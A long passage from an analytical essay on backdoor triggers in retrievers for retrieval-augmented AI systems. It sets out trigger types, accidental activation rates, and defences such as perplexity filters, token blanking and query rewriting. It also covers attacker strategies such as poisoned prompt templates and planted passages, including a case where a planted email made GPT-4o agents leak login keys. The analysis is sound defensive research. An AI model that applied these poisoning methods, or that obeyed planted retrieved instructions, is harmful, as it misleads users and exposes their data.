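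The true figure could also be close to zero. Long and colleagues trained the retriever on mostly well-formed questions, so it may detect a missing "the" only in a sentence, not in a string of nouns. Nobody seems to have tested a grammar backdoor on keyword searches, so how often ordinary search engine users would trigger one is even less certain than the table suggests. Chatbots are closer to the tested conditions because more of their users write full sentences.

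### Different users, different triggers

An average frequency can hide large differences between groups of users. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) gives the example of "truck" as a trigger. Americans may type it in normal use and set off the backdoor, while British users who write "lorry" do not. The paper is about backdoors in generative language models, but the argument applies equally to words typed into a retriever.

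If group j sends a share wⱼ of the queries and uses the trigger with frequency fⱼ, the overall natural frequency is

$$f = \sum_j w_j f_j$$

Suppose the trigger is "truck". Americans send three quarters of the queries and use the word in 0.4% of them, while British users send the rest and use it in 0.02% of theirs. The overall frequency is about 0.3%, but 98% of accidental activations affect Americans. "Truck" is therefore a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to reach British users, even though its overall frequency looks satisfactory.

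Adding "lorry" as a second trigger would help, but Yan and colleagues warn that multiple triggers can overlap in the model's representation and make it respond to clean inputs. If British users write "lorry" in 0.4% of their queries, the second trigger adds 1,000 accidental activations per million at a 100% hit rate. If it also raises the false activation rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, it adds about 1,000 false activations per million as well. Yan and colleagues try to prevent the overlap from causing false activations by linking all the chosen words to one learned vector. They report success rates near 100% with four language models, but the method would need to be tested separately on a retriever.

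Measured differences between groups are smaller than in the truck example, at least for spelling. In the 2018 search study, the youngest users made 29% more mistakes per word than the oldest, and younger users were also more likely to write complete sentences. Younger users would therefore probably set off triggers based on mistakes or stock phrases more often.

Differences between users also affect how many people an attack reaches. If every user sends 100 queries and each query has the same chance of containing the trigger, then at the rates in the first table, 55% of users would accidentally activate the backdoor at least once with "author", 9% with the political keywords and 85% with grammatical mistakes. In practice, some people ask about books every day and others never do. The same total number of activations would then affect fewer people, and each of them would see the planted passages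 more often. Repetition could make a false claim more persuasive, but it could also make users suspicious.

### When accidental activation helps the attacker

An attacker who wants to spread propaganda or advertising is trying to reach users who set off the trigger by accident. A trigger that is common in ordinary queries therefore helps, as long as the planted passages look reasonable to the people who receive them. A one-sided article about TikTok can pass for an ordinary result when someone asks about TikTok, whereas an article about Pavia Cathedral is much more conspicuous in response to a question about a helicopter.

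A natural frequency near zero is an advantage, however, for an attacker who plans to enter the trigger personally or insert it into the queries of one chosen victim. Activations by other people don't help this attacker, and each one might lead to a complaint.

The total exposure A determines how soon someone could come across the attack. An operator who examined the results of n randomly chosen queries would find at least one planted passage with probability

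$$1-(1-A)^n$$

Using the rates in the first table, the chance that at least one of 100 queries sets off the trigger is 95% for "author", 27% for the political keywords and 91% for mistakes. Someone who finds a planted passage may not recognise it as planted, but an attacker can't rely on rarity to hide an attack for long if 2% or 3% of all queries expose it.

The victim's training choices can make exposure much more common. If 10% of queries contained errors, the WebQuestions retriever trained only on hard negatives would return planted passages for about 190,000 of every million queries, and more than two thirds of those 190,000 would contain no errors.

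An investigator who collects incidents of accidental activation can also use them to identify the trigger. In the "author" example, the word appears in 27% of exposed queries and 0.8% of all queries, so it is about 34 times as common among the incidents. The political keywords are about 320 times as common, although an investigator would have to consider them as a group. Mistakes are only eight times as common, and they take so many forms that a simple word count would miss them. If ordinary users never type the trigger, investigators can still find planted passages through complaints about false activations, but those complaints give no direct clue to the trigger.

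## What defenders can see of each kind of trigger

An operator can look for a backdoor before any user complains by checking the queries, the scores on ordinary tests, the stored passages and the retriever itself. Each kind of trigger is easier to spot in some of these places than in others. The string "cf" looks odd in a query, but it hardly ever occurs in a test set, so ordinary test scores are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. A name looks normal in a query but may retrieve a very odd passage.

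### Odd words in the query

A perplexity filter rejects queries that a language model considers improbable. ONION, a test from 2020, tries to find the word responsible. As *RAP* (2021) explains, a meaningless word usually raises a sentence's perplexity a lot, so ONION deletes words whose removal makes the perplexity drop sharply. The suspicion score of word i in a query x is

$$f_i = \mathrm{PPL}(x) - \mathrm{PPL}(x \text{ without word } i)$$

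The perplexities in this table are invented, but they show how the test treats different triggers.

| Query | Word removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where will the 33rd Olympic Games be held? cf" | cf | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| "What college did John Nash went to?" | went | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| "How many titles has LeBron James won?" | LeBron | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| "Who is the author of *Emma*?" | author | 20 | 70 | −50 |

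With a threshold of 10, ONION would delete only "cf". *BadPre* (2021) used that threshold on backdoored language models. When the input contained one inserted trigger word, ONION removed it and accuracy returned to normal.

ONION does much worse when the trigger is an ordinary word. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tested triggers such as "update" in instructions to a database agent. The trigger ranked 21st for suspicion on average, so a defender would have had to delete about 20 harmless words before reaching it. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) also found that ONION missed most triggers that preserved the sentence's syntax.

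Nobody seems to have tested ONION on names in retrieval queries. A name should pass when the user is asking about that person, because the question would be incomplete without it. The same name inserted into an unrelated question might well look suspicious. Tests that insert keywords at random, as BadRAG's did, could therefore make a natural trigger look easier to detect than it would be in practice.

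A filter may well detect grammatical mistakes, but it can't treat them as signs of an attack if a tenth of ordinary queries contain them.

Optimised phrases fall between these extremes. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen and colleagues compared their triggers with gibberish from an earlier search method and with phrases of rare but real words. The table shows how often the whole attack succeeded. The unfiltered figures are ranges over four combinations of language model and retriever, because the study doesn't specify which combination it used with the filter.

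| Trigger | Driving, no filter | Driving, filter | Questions, no filter | Questions, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 37–43% | 5% | 37–64% | 24% |
| Rare real words | 38–50% | 43% | 44–62% | 42% |
| *AgentPoison* phrase | 55–60% | 47% | 59–73% | 61% |

The filter stopped most of the gibberish attacks on the driving agent but had little effect on the readable phrases. *MemPoison* (2026) reports the opposite for *AgentPoison*, whose success fell to zero when a filter rejected texts with a perplexity above 75. That filter checked records before an agent stored them in memory, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

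The choice of perplexity threshold probably matters too. Queries with an *AgentPoison* trigger had an average perplexity of 15 for the driving agent, 77 for the question-answering agent and 505 for the medical one. A threshold of 75 would let most of the driving queries through and stop nearly all the medical ones. But Chen and colleagues found that ordinary queries to each agent had about the same perplexity as triggered ones, so this threshold would also reject most legitimate medical requests.

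### Blanking out words

*BadRAG* (Xue et al., 2024) proposes a test that takes a query and the passage it retrieved, replaces each query token in turn with a blank, and recalculates the similarity each time. If a single token is responsible for the match, replacing it makes the similarity drop sharply. In the basketball example, the planted passage scores 7 with the name and 0 without it. Most ordinary questions spread their meaning over several words, so replacing one token lowers the similarity less.

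The test separated triggered from clean queries well when the trigger was one token long. With two-token triggers, blanking a single token often left the similarity high. Blanking two tokens solved this, but a defender doesn't know the trigger's length, and blanking more tokens also damages clean queries. If two of the three words in "Who directed *Jaws*?" are missing, little remains for any passage to match, and the scores of clean and triggered queries overlap.

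The test also takes more computation for longer triggers. A ten-token query has 10 single tokens, 45 pairs and 120 sets of three to blank out, so checking every trigger of up to three tokens takes 175 recalculations.

Xue and colleagues tested only their own attack, so the following claims about other triggers are inferences. The test should work well for "cf", and it should also work for "author" in a backdoored retriever. With "author" removed, "Who is the ___ of *Emma*?" would still match passages about the novel, but the article on Pavia Cathedral would drop in the ranking.

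Names are harder to detect by removing words from the question, because genuine results depend on them too. Without the name in "How many titles has LeBron James won?", a genuine biography also loses most of its similarity to the question. A fair test would compare planted and genuine passages for questions about the same person. Nutrition questions have no single word to remove, and removing one word from "Can you tell me" leaves the other three. A single grammatical mistake should be easy to find with this method, but a question with two mistakes might still trigger the backdoor after one is removed.

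### Which triggers survive query rewriting

A defender can rewrite questions without finding the trigger. Long and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase the faulty questions before retrieval. The table gives hit rates from their smaller collection of 210,000 passages.

| Results counted (k) | Error-free questions | Faulty questions | Faulty questions after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15% | 6.59% | 0.10% |
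| 10 | 0.30% | 8.71% | 0.20% |
| 25 | 0.64% | 11.76% | 0.44% |
| 50 | 1.43% | 15.26% | 1.33% |

Rewriting queries removed the backdoor's entire effect. Long and colleagues still consider it an impractical defence, since developers would have to set it up before they know about the attack, and it may change a query's meaning. The first objection seems weak because a chatbot developer may already rewrite follow-up questions to make sense on their own, which would also correct most mistakes. The second is more serious. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) found that automatic paraphrasing can significantly change a query's meaning, and it also makes each search slower and more expensive.

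A good rewriter changes a query's wording but keeps its meaning, so a trigger that is essential to the meaning should survive. The closest evidence comes from attacks that target particular questions or groups of them. *MIRAGE* (2025) aims each planted document at a cluster of things users might want to know, which resembles a narrow topic. Rewriting the queries lowered its success rate only from 78.3% to 75.1% on biomedical questions. With the altered retriever in *DisarmRAG*, more than 99% of paraphrased questions still retrieved the planted instruction.

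Planted passages can survive rewriting even when the retriever is unmodified. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) found that its passages, each written for one question, remained effective after paraphrasing. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, paraphrasing typically reduced retrieval in the top five by less than 10% across 11 datasets. Rewriting was an effective defense in *Machine Against the RAG*, where the planted documents were tuned to one exact wording.

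None of these experiments used a name, the word "author" or the word "how" as a trigger. Only the first row of the next table is based on a direct measurement.

| Trigger | Possible rewriting | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical mistake | "Which college did John Nash attend?" | Disappears | Measured |
| Name | "What is LeBron James's total number of titles?" | Survives | Reasoning |
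| Topic | "Does eating salt harm your health?" | Survives | Reasoning, with support from *MIRAGE* |
| "author" | "Who wrote *Emma*?" | Survives sometimes | Reasoning |
| "how" | "What is the height of the actor who plays Hagrid?" | Survives sometimes | Reasoning |
| "Can you tell me" | "Where will the 33rd Olympic Games take place?" | Usually disappears | Reasoning |
| "cf" | The rewriter drops the string or copies it | Depends on the rewriter | Reasoning |

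Rewriting the request weakened one meaningless trigger in *AgentPoison* but not another. The driving agent's trigger was "Be safe and make a discipline", which a rewriter can treat as part of the request. Retrieval success was 78% after rewriting, about the same as before. The medical agent's trigger, "mitchell stadiums", has nothing to do with patient records, and rewriting reduced retrieval success from 97–100% to 34%.

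The third agent doesn't fit this pattern. Its trigger was a string of words about an election and Tasmania, yet retrieval succeeded 94% of the time after rewriting, compared with 58% to 67% before. Rewriting is unlikely to have helped the attack that much, so the two tests probably used different settings. *MemPoison* found that paraphrasing almost completely stopped the *AgentPoison* attack on agent memories, whichever language model did the paraphrasing.

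Rewriting can also add a trigger. Some users ask "Who wrote *Emma*?", and a rewriter may turn that into "author of *Emma*". If a share r of the queries with the trigger keep it, and a share a of the others acquire it, the frequency after rewriting is

$$f' = rf + a(1-f)$$

Suppose "author" occurs in 0.8% of queries, and rewriting removes it from half of them and adds it to 0.5% of the others. The new frequency is about 0.9%, so rewriting would slightly increase accidental activations. An operator can check for this by counting the queries in the log that contain the word before and after rewriting.

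### Whether an ordinary benchmark shows the damage

Operators often test a new retriever on a standard set of questions. If a share f of the questions contain the trigger and the backdoor lowers the score on each of those by d points, the average score falls by f × d points.

Xu and colleagues found that "author" lowered F1 on HotpotQA by 28.4 points with the E5 retriever, and "how" lowered it by 30.9. The first two rows below use the frequencies of "author" in TriviaQA and MuSiQue because its frequency in HotpotQA is unknown. The next two rows use assumed frequencies.

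| Share of questions with the trigger | Fall in average F1, "author" | Fall in average F1, "how" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.23 points | 0.25 points |
| 3.0% | 0.85 points | 0.93 points |
| 5% | 1.42 points | 1.54 points |
| 10% | 2.84 points | 3.09 points |
| Share needed for a fall of 1.92 points | 6.8% | 6.2% |

The last row uses 1.92 points because backdoor training changed the scores on questions without the trigger by up to that much. Half of the 12 changes were gains and half losses, so an operator couldn't tell a fall of this size from the normal effects of retraining. But the largest change was a gain, and the largest loss was 1.52 points. If the row used 1.52 points instead, a frequency of 5.4% would be enough for "author" and 4.9% for "how".

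The damage from "author" would be too small to distinguish from this variation at either measured frequency. The word "how" is probably more common in question sets, since it begins questions such as "how many" and "how tall". If it occurred in 10% of questions, the loss would be about three points and an operator might well investigate. Searching HotpotQA for the word would show whether its frequency is above the 6.2% threshold.

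Splitting the results by word would make the damage much easier to see. On the 90 HotpotQA questions that already contained "author", F1 fell by 34.7 points with E5. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to check thousands of words, and some will show large drops by chance.

Suppose the difference between two retrievers' scores has a standard deviation of 50 points across questions, and a defender checks the trigger and 5,000 harmless words.

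| Questions per word | Standard error | Harmless words with a drop of at least 28.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 points | About 270 |
| 30 | 9 points | About 5 |
| 90 | 5 points | Almost none |

A test set of 1,000 questions would contain "author" about eight times at TriviaQA's frequency, which is too few. The defender would need roughly 11,000 questions to get 90 that contain it.

The same formula suggests that a topic trigger is risky for the attacker on a specialised service. In Clop and Teglia's experiment, about half of the top results on the medical collection were relevant, and the nutrition backdoor put the attacker's document first 97% of the time. If 10% of a medical benchmark's questions were about nutrition, the share of relevant top results would fall by about five points. A rare token would cause almost no loss on any benchmark because the questions wouldn't contain it.

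If an attacker plants a passage without modifying the retriever, a benchmark run on a public collection can't reveal the attack because the passage isn't there. The operator has to run the benchmark on the live collection and, as with the grammar backdoor, check more than whether the correct passage appears.

### The text that the trigger retrieves

A passage can look unnatural even when its trigger looks natural, so the table compares what a defender would find in the query and in the collection.

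| Attack | In the query | In the collection |
|---|---|---|
| *TrojanRAG*, rare string | An odd token | Fluent passages on the question's subject |
| *Phantom* | A name | A passage with a long run of machine-chosen tokens |
| *BadRAG* | A political keyword | A short odd prefix, then a fluent text |
| Nutrition backdoor | An ordinary question | A fluent document with an instruction in it |
| Grammar backdoor | A mistake | Passages with mistakes |
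| Pavia Cathedral | The word "author" | A genuine article |
| Code search | The word "file" | Vulnerable code with an added marker |

A defender who inspects only queries would probably miss *Phantom*, and one who inspects only passages could miss *TrojanRAG*. The cathedral attack would pass both inspections.

Long and colleagues compared two filters on 210,000 Wikipedia passages, 100 passages with inserted mistakes and ten gibberish passages from an earlier attack. One filter used the average log-likelihood of each passage under GPT-2, a small language model. A wide gap separated the gibberish scores from the Wikipedia scores, although ten passages are a small sample. The scores of the passages with mistakes overlapped with those of the Wikipedia passages.

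Averaging may also explain how BadRAG's passages escape this filter. Xue and colleagues found that GPT-2's average log-likelihood hardly distinguished them from clean text, because the odd prefix is much shorter than the fluent text after it. A defender could instead look for the least likely stretch of a passage. In the following example, fluent tokens have a log-likelihood of −3, odd or mistaken ones −9, and every passage is 200 tokens long.

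| Passage | Average | Worst stretch of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 12 mistakes, spread evenly | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| 20 odd tokens, then fluent text | −3.6 | −9.0 |
| 128 odd tokens, then fluent text | −6.8 | −9.0 |

A filter that checks short stretches of text should expose a BadRAG prefix but would do little against grammatical mistakes. It would also flag tables, formulas and foreign names in legitimate documents. Xue and colleagues did not test this version of the filter. *Phantom*'s passages should be easier to catch, since most used 128 optimised tokens just for retrieval, and Chaudhari and colleagues also optimised part of the document to overcome the language model's safety training.

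How well a likelihood filter works depends heavily on the collection and on how the attacker produced the text. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applied a GPT-2 perplexity threshold to PoisonedRAG's own passages and missed all of them. The threshold missed only 6.2% of the new passages that the researchers wrote for a medical collection using the same attack's template. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter tested on one collection will work on another.

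The second filter looks for passages with unusually long vectors. With the dot product, a planted passage of vector v has to satisfy

$$\lVert v \rVert > \frac{c(q)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \cos\theta}$$

where c(q) is the score to beat and θ is the angle between the query and the passage. In the basketball example, the name only shifts the query to (2, 1, 1), so a passage pointing along the third axis needs a length of more than 6. The legitimate villain passage has a length of 2.8. After poisoned training, the triggered query is at (2, 1, 3), and a length just above 2 is enough. A trigger that an ordinary encoder barely notices therefore needs a conspicuous passage, while a backdoored retriever can make do with an inconspicuous one. This may be why the passages with grammatical mistakes also had normal vector lengths.

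Xue and colleagues say that BadRAG doesn't rely on long vectors and that this filter misses its passages, but a later test suggests that length helps a good deal. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that BadRAG succeeded 81% of the time with the dot product but only 35% with cosine similarity, which ignores length. *Phantom*'s success rate fell from 97% to zero. The choice of similarity measure probably explains most of the conflict between that benchmark and *Phantom*'s own results, because the zero came from a test with cosine similarity. If the retriever works well with cosine similarity, an operator could switch to it instead of filtering.

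Zhang and colleagues report that defences that try to detect poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most of the 13 attacks in their benchmark.

Code search shows more clearly that one half of an attack, the marker in the poisoned code, can be easier to see than the other, the trigger in the query. According to *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, a detector called KillBadCode found every poisoned sample from effective versions of the 2023 attack, because their markers were statistically unusual. A defender could therefore detect the attack without noticing anything odd about query words like "file".

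### Detectors that examine the retriever

Some detectors look for a trigger by testing candidates. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes one for language models, in which the defender inserts each of about 24,000 vocabulary tokens into some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the harmful behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million trials. A defender could adapt the method to a retriever by checking whether a token pulls unrelated queries toward the same passages.

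A search through a list of tokens doesn't depend on how natural the trigger is. It could find "author" as well as "cf" if both are listed, although a common word may have strong legitimate effects that make the result harder to interpret. The trigger's length matters much more, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. If the trigger is a topic like nutrition or a general style, there is no particular token to find, though some related words might produce part of the effect.

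Other detectors look for unusual groups among the vectors of real queries, so they need a sample that contains the trigger. Xu and colleagues tested seven detectors on the trigger "author", using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, eight of which contained the word, and 1,000 from MuSiQue, 30 of which did. The detectors that first had to learn a pattern learned it from 128 randomly chosen questions. About a third of such samples from TriviaQA would contain no "author" question, compared with fewer than 2% of those from MuSiQue.

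Five of the seven detectors separated the "author" questions from the rest fairly well on MuSiQue when the attacker had not tried to hide the backdoor. Xu and colleagues also showed that attackers can make these backdoors harder to detect. They did not run the detectors on "how" or "##", so the effect of trigger frequency can only be inferred. A more common trigger gives this kind of detector more examples to work with. If the trigger is a rare string that users never type, the detector has no examples, so the defender has to generate the test queries.

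## Which triggers real attackers could use at scale

Attackers who type their own queries can use a trigger that nobody else would write, but those who want to mislead the public need one that people already use in their queries. The table matches attackers' aims with triggers from the earlier experiments and lists the access assumed for each attack.

| Aim | Trigger | Who puts it in the query | Access needed | Experiment |
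|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden control of a system | Rare token | The attacker | Retriever's training, collection | *TrojanRAG* |
| Hidden control of an agent | Optimised phrase | The attacker | Retriever weights (to read), agent's records | *AgentPoison* |
| Misleading people about a brand or person | Name | The user | Retriever weights (to read), collection | *Phantom* |
| Misleading people about a subject | Keywords | The user | Retriever weights (to read), collection | *BadRAG* |
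| Misleading people about a subject | Whole topic | The user | Training data, collection | Nutrition backdoor |
| Spam | Grammatical mistakes | The user | Training data, collection | *Whispers in Grammars* |
| Disruption | Everyday word | The user | Retriever's training | *Backdoor in the Loop* |

Reading a retriever's weights is usually much easier than influencing its training, because the victim doesn't have to use anything supplied by the attacker. Adding documents to the collection is easy if it draws on public web pages or incoming email, but hard if a company writes all the documents itself.

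### Attackers who send the queries

An attacker who sends the queries also receives the answers. The attack therefore harms other people only if the system does more than answer, such as running commands, or if the attacker publishes the output, as in the scenario Cheng and colleagues imagined.

The attack can still scale across systems. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* points out that developers commonly build on pre-trained models from public hubs such as Hugging Face. One backdoored retriever could therefore end up in many products, and the same trigger string would work in all of them. The attacker would also need a planted passage in each product's collection, which is realistic mainly when the products search the public web.

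An attacker who chooses the query may not need a backdoor. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that in early 2025 a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have planted text on the web months earlier and then sent Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max a query that made its search tool retrieve that text. Ordinary search can find a page if the query is distinctive enough. A trained trigger is more useful when the planted text has nothing in common with the query, or when the attacker wants to hide the connection between them.

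### Getting a rare trigger into other people's queries

Users won't type an attacker's phrase by chance, but they may paste it as part of a shared prompt template. *AIP* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) studies templates that people share on GitHub, Reddit and other sites and add to their own questions. The attacker publishes a useful-looking template, such as one that asks for cost-effective treatments, and plants five documents whose wording matches it. The retriever should return them only when someone uses the template to ask about a subject the attacker chose, such as parasites.

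The trigger is a short sequence of words that read naturally together but rarely occur in typical text. A language model works it into both the template and the documents. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, then rewrites both to maximise

$$F = \lambda_1 f_1 - \lambda_2 f_2 + \lambda_3 f_3$$

Here f₁ is the similarity between the planted documents and targeted questions with the template, f₂ is the similarity between legitimate documents and those questions, and f₃ is the similarity between legitimate documents and other questions with the template. The weights λ set the balance between the three. To compute these similarities, the attacker needs embeddings from the target's encoder or a similar one, but not the retriever's weights.

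The second column below gives the share of targeted questions for which the system produced the attacker's answer. The other two give the share of untargeted questions it answered correctly. The retriever was DPR, with k = 5.

| Collection | Attacker's answer | Correct answers before the attack | Correct answers with the template and planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSquad (medical questions) | 95% | 44% | 60% |
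| AmazonQA (products) | 92% | 38% | 44% |
| MoviesQA (films) | 94% | 35% | 40% |

The template seems to improve answers to other questions, which would give people a reason to keep using it and recommend it. But the researchers had a language model adapt the collections to their templates, so the benefit may be smaller on an ordinary collection.

The success rates come from a narrow test. Many of them are multiples of 1/21, which suggests sets of only 21 questions, and the questions were rewordings of a base question. The main results also don't include targeted questions asked without the template, so it's unclear how much the template adds. The planted documents recommend a treatment for parasites, so some would probably be retrieved even without it.

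The attack usually still worked after small edits to the template. On MedSquad, changing one word lowered its success rate from 95% to 83%, and changing five lowered it to 76%. The number of people who adopt the template probably limits the attack more. If 1% of a service's queries used it and 0.5% of those concerned parasites, only 50 queries in a million would meet both conditions. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not test whether people would trust or adopt their templates.

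Companies already insert text into users' prompts. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 examples from 31 companies in links sent by email. All 31 were real businesses, and some of the tools for making these buttons are freely available.

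These prompts target the assistant's memory, so they are neither retrieval attacks nor backdoors. They show that a single click can deliver an outsider's text, which could include a rare trigger. But the companies didn't need a trigger because they could give the assistant instructions directly. A trigger would be useful only if the assistant blocked such instructions or users were likely to notice them. Microsoft gives no success rate and says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

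Software could also add the trigger. Many downloadable language models come with a chat template, which formats each prompt before the model processes it. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* explains that a malicious template can add hidden instructions without changing the model's weights. In a simple RAG system, the template would probably act too late to affect retrieval, because the retriever has already received the user's question. But in agentic search, the language model writes the queries, so an altered template could influence what it searches for. None of the retrieval experiments tested this.

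### Attackers who want to mislead the public

Names and topics are the natural triggers for propaganda or commercial sabotage. An attacker who can't influence the retriever's training would probably do best to choose a distinctive name and target a freely downloadable retriever. The attack then scales to other systems that use the same retriever, but less reliably to systems that use a different one, since *Phantom*'s documents transferred poorly in laboratory tests. A topic is the better choice for an attacker who can influence the training, because it also covers people who never mention the name.

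### Attackers who want spam or disruption

A spammer wants to reach people whatever they ask about, so a trigger tied to one subject would miss most of them. Grammatical mistakes and everyday words avoid this problem, but using them as triggers requires influence over the retriever's training. Long and colleagues also planted 10,000 passages, which a spammer might manage on an open platform but would struggle to do in a company's document store.

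An everyday word is better suited as a trigger for disruption, because the attack by Xu and colleagues only requires a victim to adopt the retriever, and the attacker doesn't have to plant any passages.

A very common trigger can work against this attacker, though. If a tenth of all answers became useless, the operator would probably replace the retriever, even if no one suspected an attack. A trigger word that appears in 1% of queries does less damage per day but could go unnoticed for longer, so it could do more harm overall.

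### Attacks that need no trigger

Using a name as a trigger adds little unless the attacker wants the page to stay out of results for other questions. When someone asks about Netflix, a well-matched page about Netflix can reach them through ordinary relevance, without a backdoor. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on questions about public figures worked much like this.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* makes the case that attackers can do without triggers for other questions too. Given a user's likely question q and a text D that the attacker wants retrieved, a program looks for a short prefix x that maximises

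$$f(x) = \cos\bigl(E(q),\, E(x \,\Vert\, D)\bigr)$$

where x‖D is the prefix followed by the text. It samples many prefixes, keeps those with the highest scores and samples again from similar ones. The $0.21 mentioned earlier can pay for a complete search of up to 150,000 calls to the embedding service. The study calls the prefix a "trigger fragment", but it belongs to the planted text, so the user's question contains nothing unusual.

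Without a prefix, the planted text never reached the top five in any of the 11 collections. Adding a prefix of five to ten tokens put it in the top five almost every time in most collections. In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject, and a single planted email led a system of several GPT-4o agents to send out the user's private login keys in more than 80% of trials.

The method requires the attacker to anticipate questions and plant passages in the collection. Covering 1,000 different questions could take as many as 1,000 passages. The computing would cost only about $210, so planting the passages would be the harder part.

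Second, the attacker has to know or guess the embedding model. Passages optimised for seven other models reached the top five results of OpenAI's model for only 0% to 30% of questions. Passages optimised for OpenAI's model did better on other models, averaging 74% across the models tested. These figures are rough. Nearly all are multiples of ten, so each probably comes from about ten questions.

Other recent attacks try to remove the first requirement. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* (ICLR 2026) describes an attacker who knows neither the queries nor the retriever's weights and uses a language model to write the planted passages. *Someone Hid It* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) and *MIRAGE* also propose attacks that don't depend on particular queries.

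A benchmark by Zhang and colleagues allows a partial comparison between attacks with and without triggers. Two of the attacks use no trigger. CorruptRAG-AK plants a false answer to a known question, and JamInject plants an instruction to refuse to answer one. The other three make the system refuse any question that contains a trigger. The table gives the range of success rates across five question sets, first with the standard collections and then with extra passages that contain correct answers.

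| Attack | Trigger | Intended result | Standard collections | Some extra correct passages | Many extra correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AK | No | False answer | 88–99% | 47–66% | 12–44% |
| JamInject | No | Refusal | 68–100% | 0–3% | 0–2% |
| *AgentPoison* | Yes | Refusal | 99–100% | 0–5% | 0–3% |
| *BadRAG* | Yes | Refusal | 0–35% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| *Phantom* | Yes | Refusal | 0% | 0% | 0% |

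The first *AgentPoison* range excludes one dataset, BoolQ, which has a published success rate of 0% despite perfect retrieval. The 0% may be a misprint.

CorruptRAG-AK withstood the extra passages far better than any attack with a trigger. The lack of a trigger can't be the only reason, because JamInject has no trigger either and failed almost completely. The comparison is evidence against using trigger-optimised passages at scale, but it doesn't show how a trained backdoor would perform in the larger collections, because all five attacks leave the retriever unmodified.

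### What a trained trigger adds

A trained trigger can affect more questions than passages written for known questions. To cover the 8,000 "author" questions in the earlier example individually, an attacker would have to predict them, spend up to $1,700 and plant as many as 8,000 passages. With a backdoored retriever, the attacker needs only one existing article.

A trigger can also target people more precisely than a page that ranks well for a question, which reaches everyone who asks it. The trigger can select people by how they write or by a combination of words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) does this with a backdoored language model rather than a retriever. Its triggers combine one to five ordinary terms from a field, which can appear anywhere in the message, so the attacker can pick out people who stream video or care for a patient with dementia. Requiring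 more terms narrows the group and reduces unwanted activations.

Triggers may be less exact than attackers intend. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activated backdoors in language models, and in some models a single token from it was enough. If retrievers behave the same way, a backdoor meant to require three words might respond to two, and would then reach many people outside the chosen group. Training on incomplete combinations, as some of the classifier attacks do, should reduce the problem.

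The third advantage of a trained trigger is concealment. If an attacker plants a passage to target a question, an operator who tries that question will see the passage in the results. With a trained trigger, the same question can return normal results until someone adds the trigger word, and the document returned then can be genuine.

Whether these advantages justify the effort depends on the attacker's aim. A company that wants favourable answers about its own products gains little from a trigger and can more easily publish favourable pages. An attacker who wants to promote an unrelated document, or to affect only certain users, has more reason to backdoor the retriever.

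### Incidents up to December 2026

As of December 2026, there seem to be no publicly known cases of a backdoored retriever in actual use. The known incidents involve other kinds of tampering, though reports often describe them in similar terms.

Tampered models appear on public hubs. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of the more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%. Such code can run as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft distinguishes this from a backdoor learned in the weights, which contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to find. The count is therefore evidence that attackers use model hubs, but not that they have published models with hidden triggers.

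Even the examples of real attacks that security companies give can be demonstrations. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says that attacks with hidden triggers have already happened "in the wild" and names PoisonGPT, a language model that researchers altered to state a falsehood and uploaded to show that this was possible.

The best-documented attempt to influence AI answers with planted web content involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) judges that the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. Earlier investigations had found its articles among the web search results that chatbots use, and DFRLab also found them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This is ordinary content manipulation on a large scale, since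 the articles compete for relevance like any others and nobody had to alter a retriever or teach it a trigger.

Evidence of deliberately poisoned training data is weaker. 0DIN's *Poison in the Pipeline* attributes a jailbreak of DeepSeek's R1 model to text that someone planted in public code repositories and that later entered the model's training data. If so, the jailbreak prompt worked somewhat like a trigger, but in a language model rather than a retriever. Outsiders don't have the training data, so they can't easily rule out that the prompt would have worked without the planted text.

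Experiments suggest that such poisoning is feasible. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents could backdoor language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest, yet the attack didn't need more documents. It's unclear whether this holds for retrievers.

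The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that backdoored retrievers are absent. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* checked analyst reports and surveys and found no figure for how often data poisoning of any kind occurs. An operator who sees an odd search result may blame poor retrieval and never test for a trigger. But attackers may also have had little reason to build such backdoors while planted pages and pre-filled prompts were easier to use.

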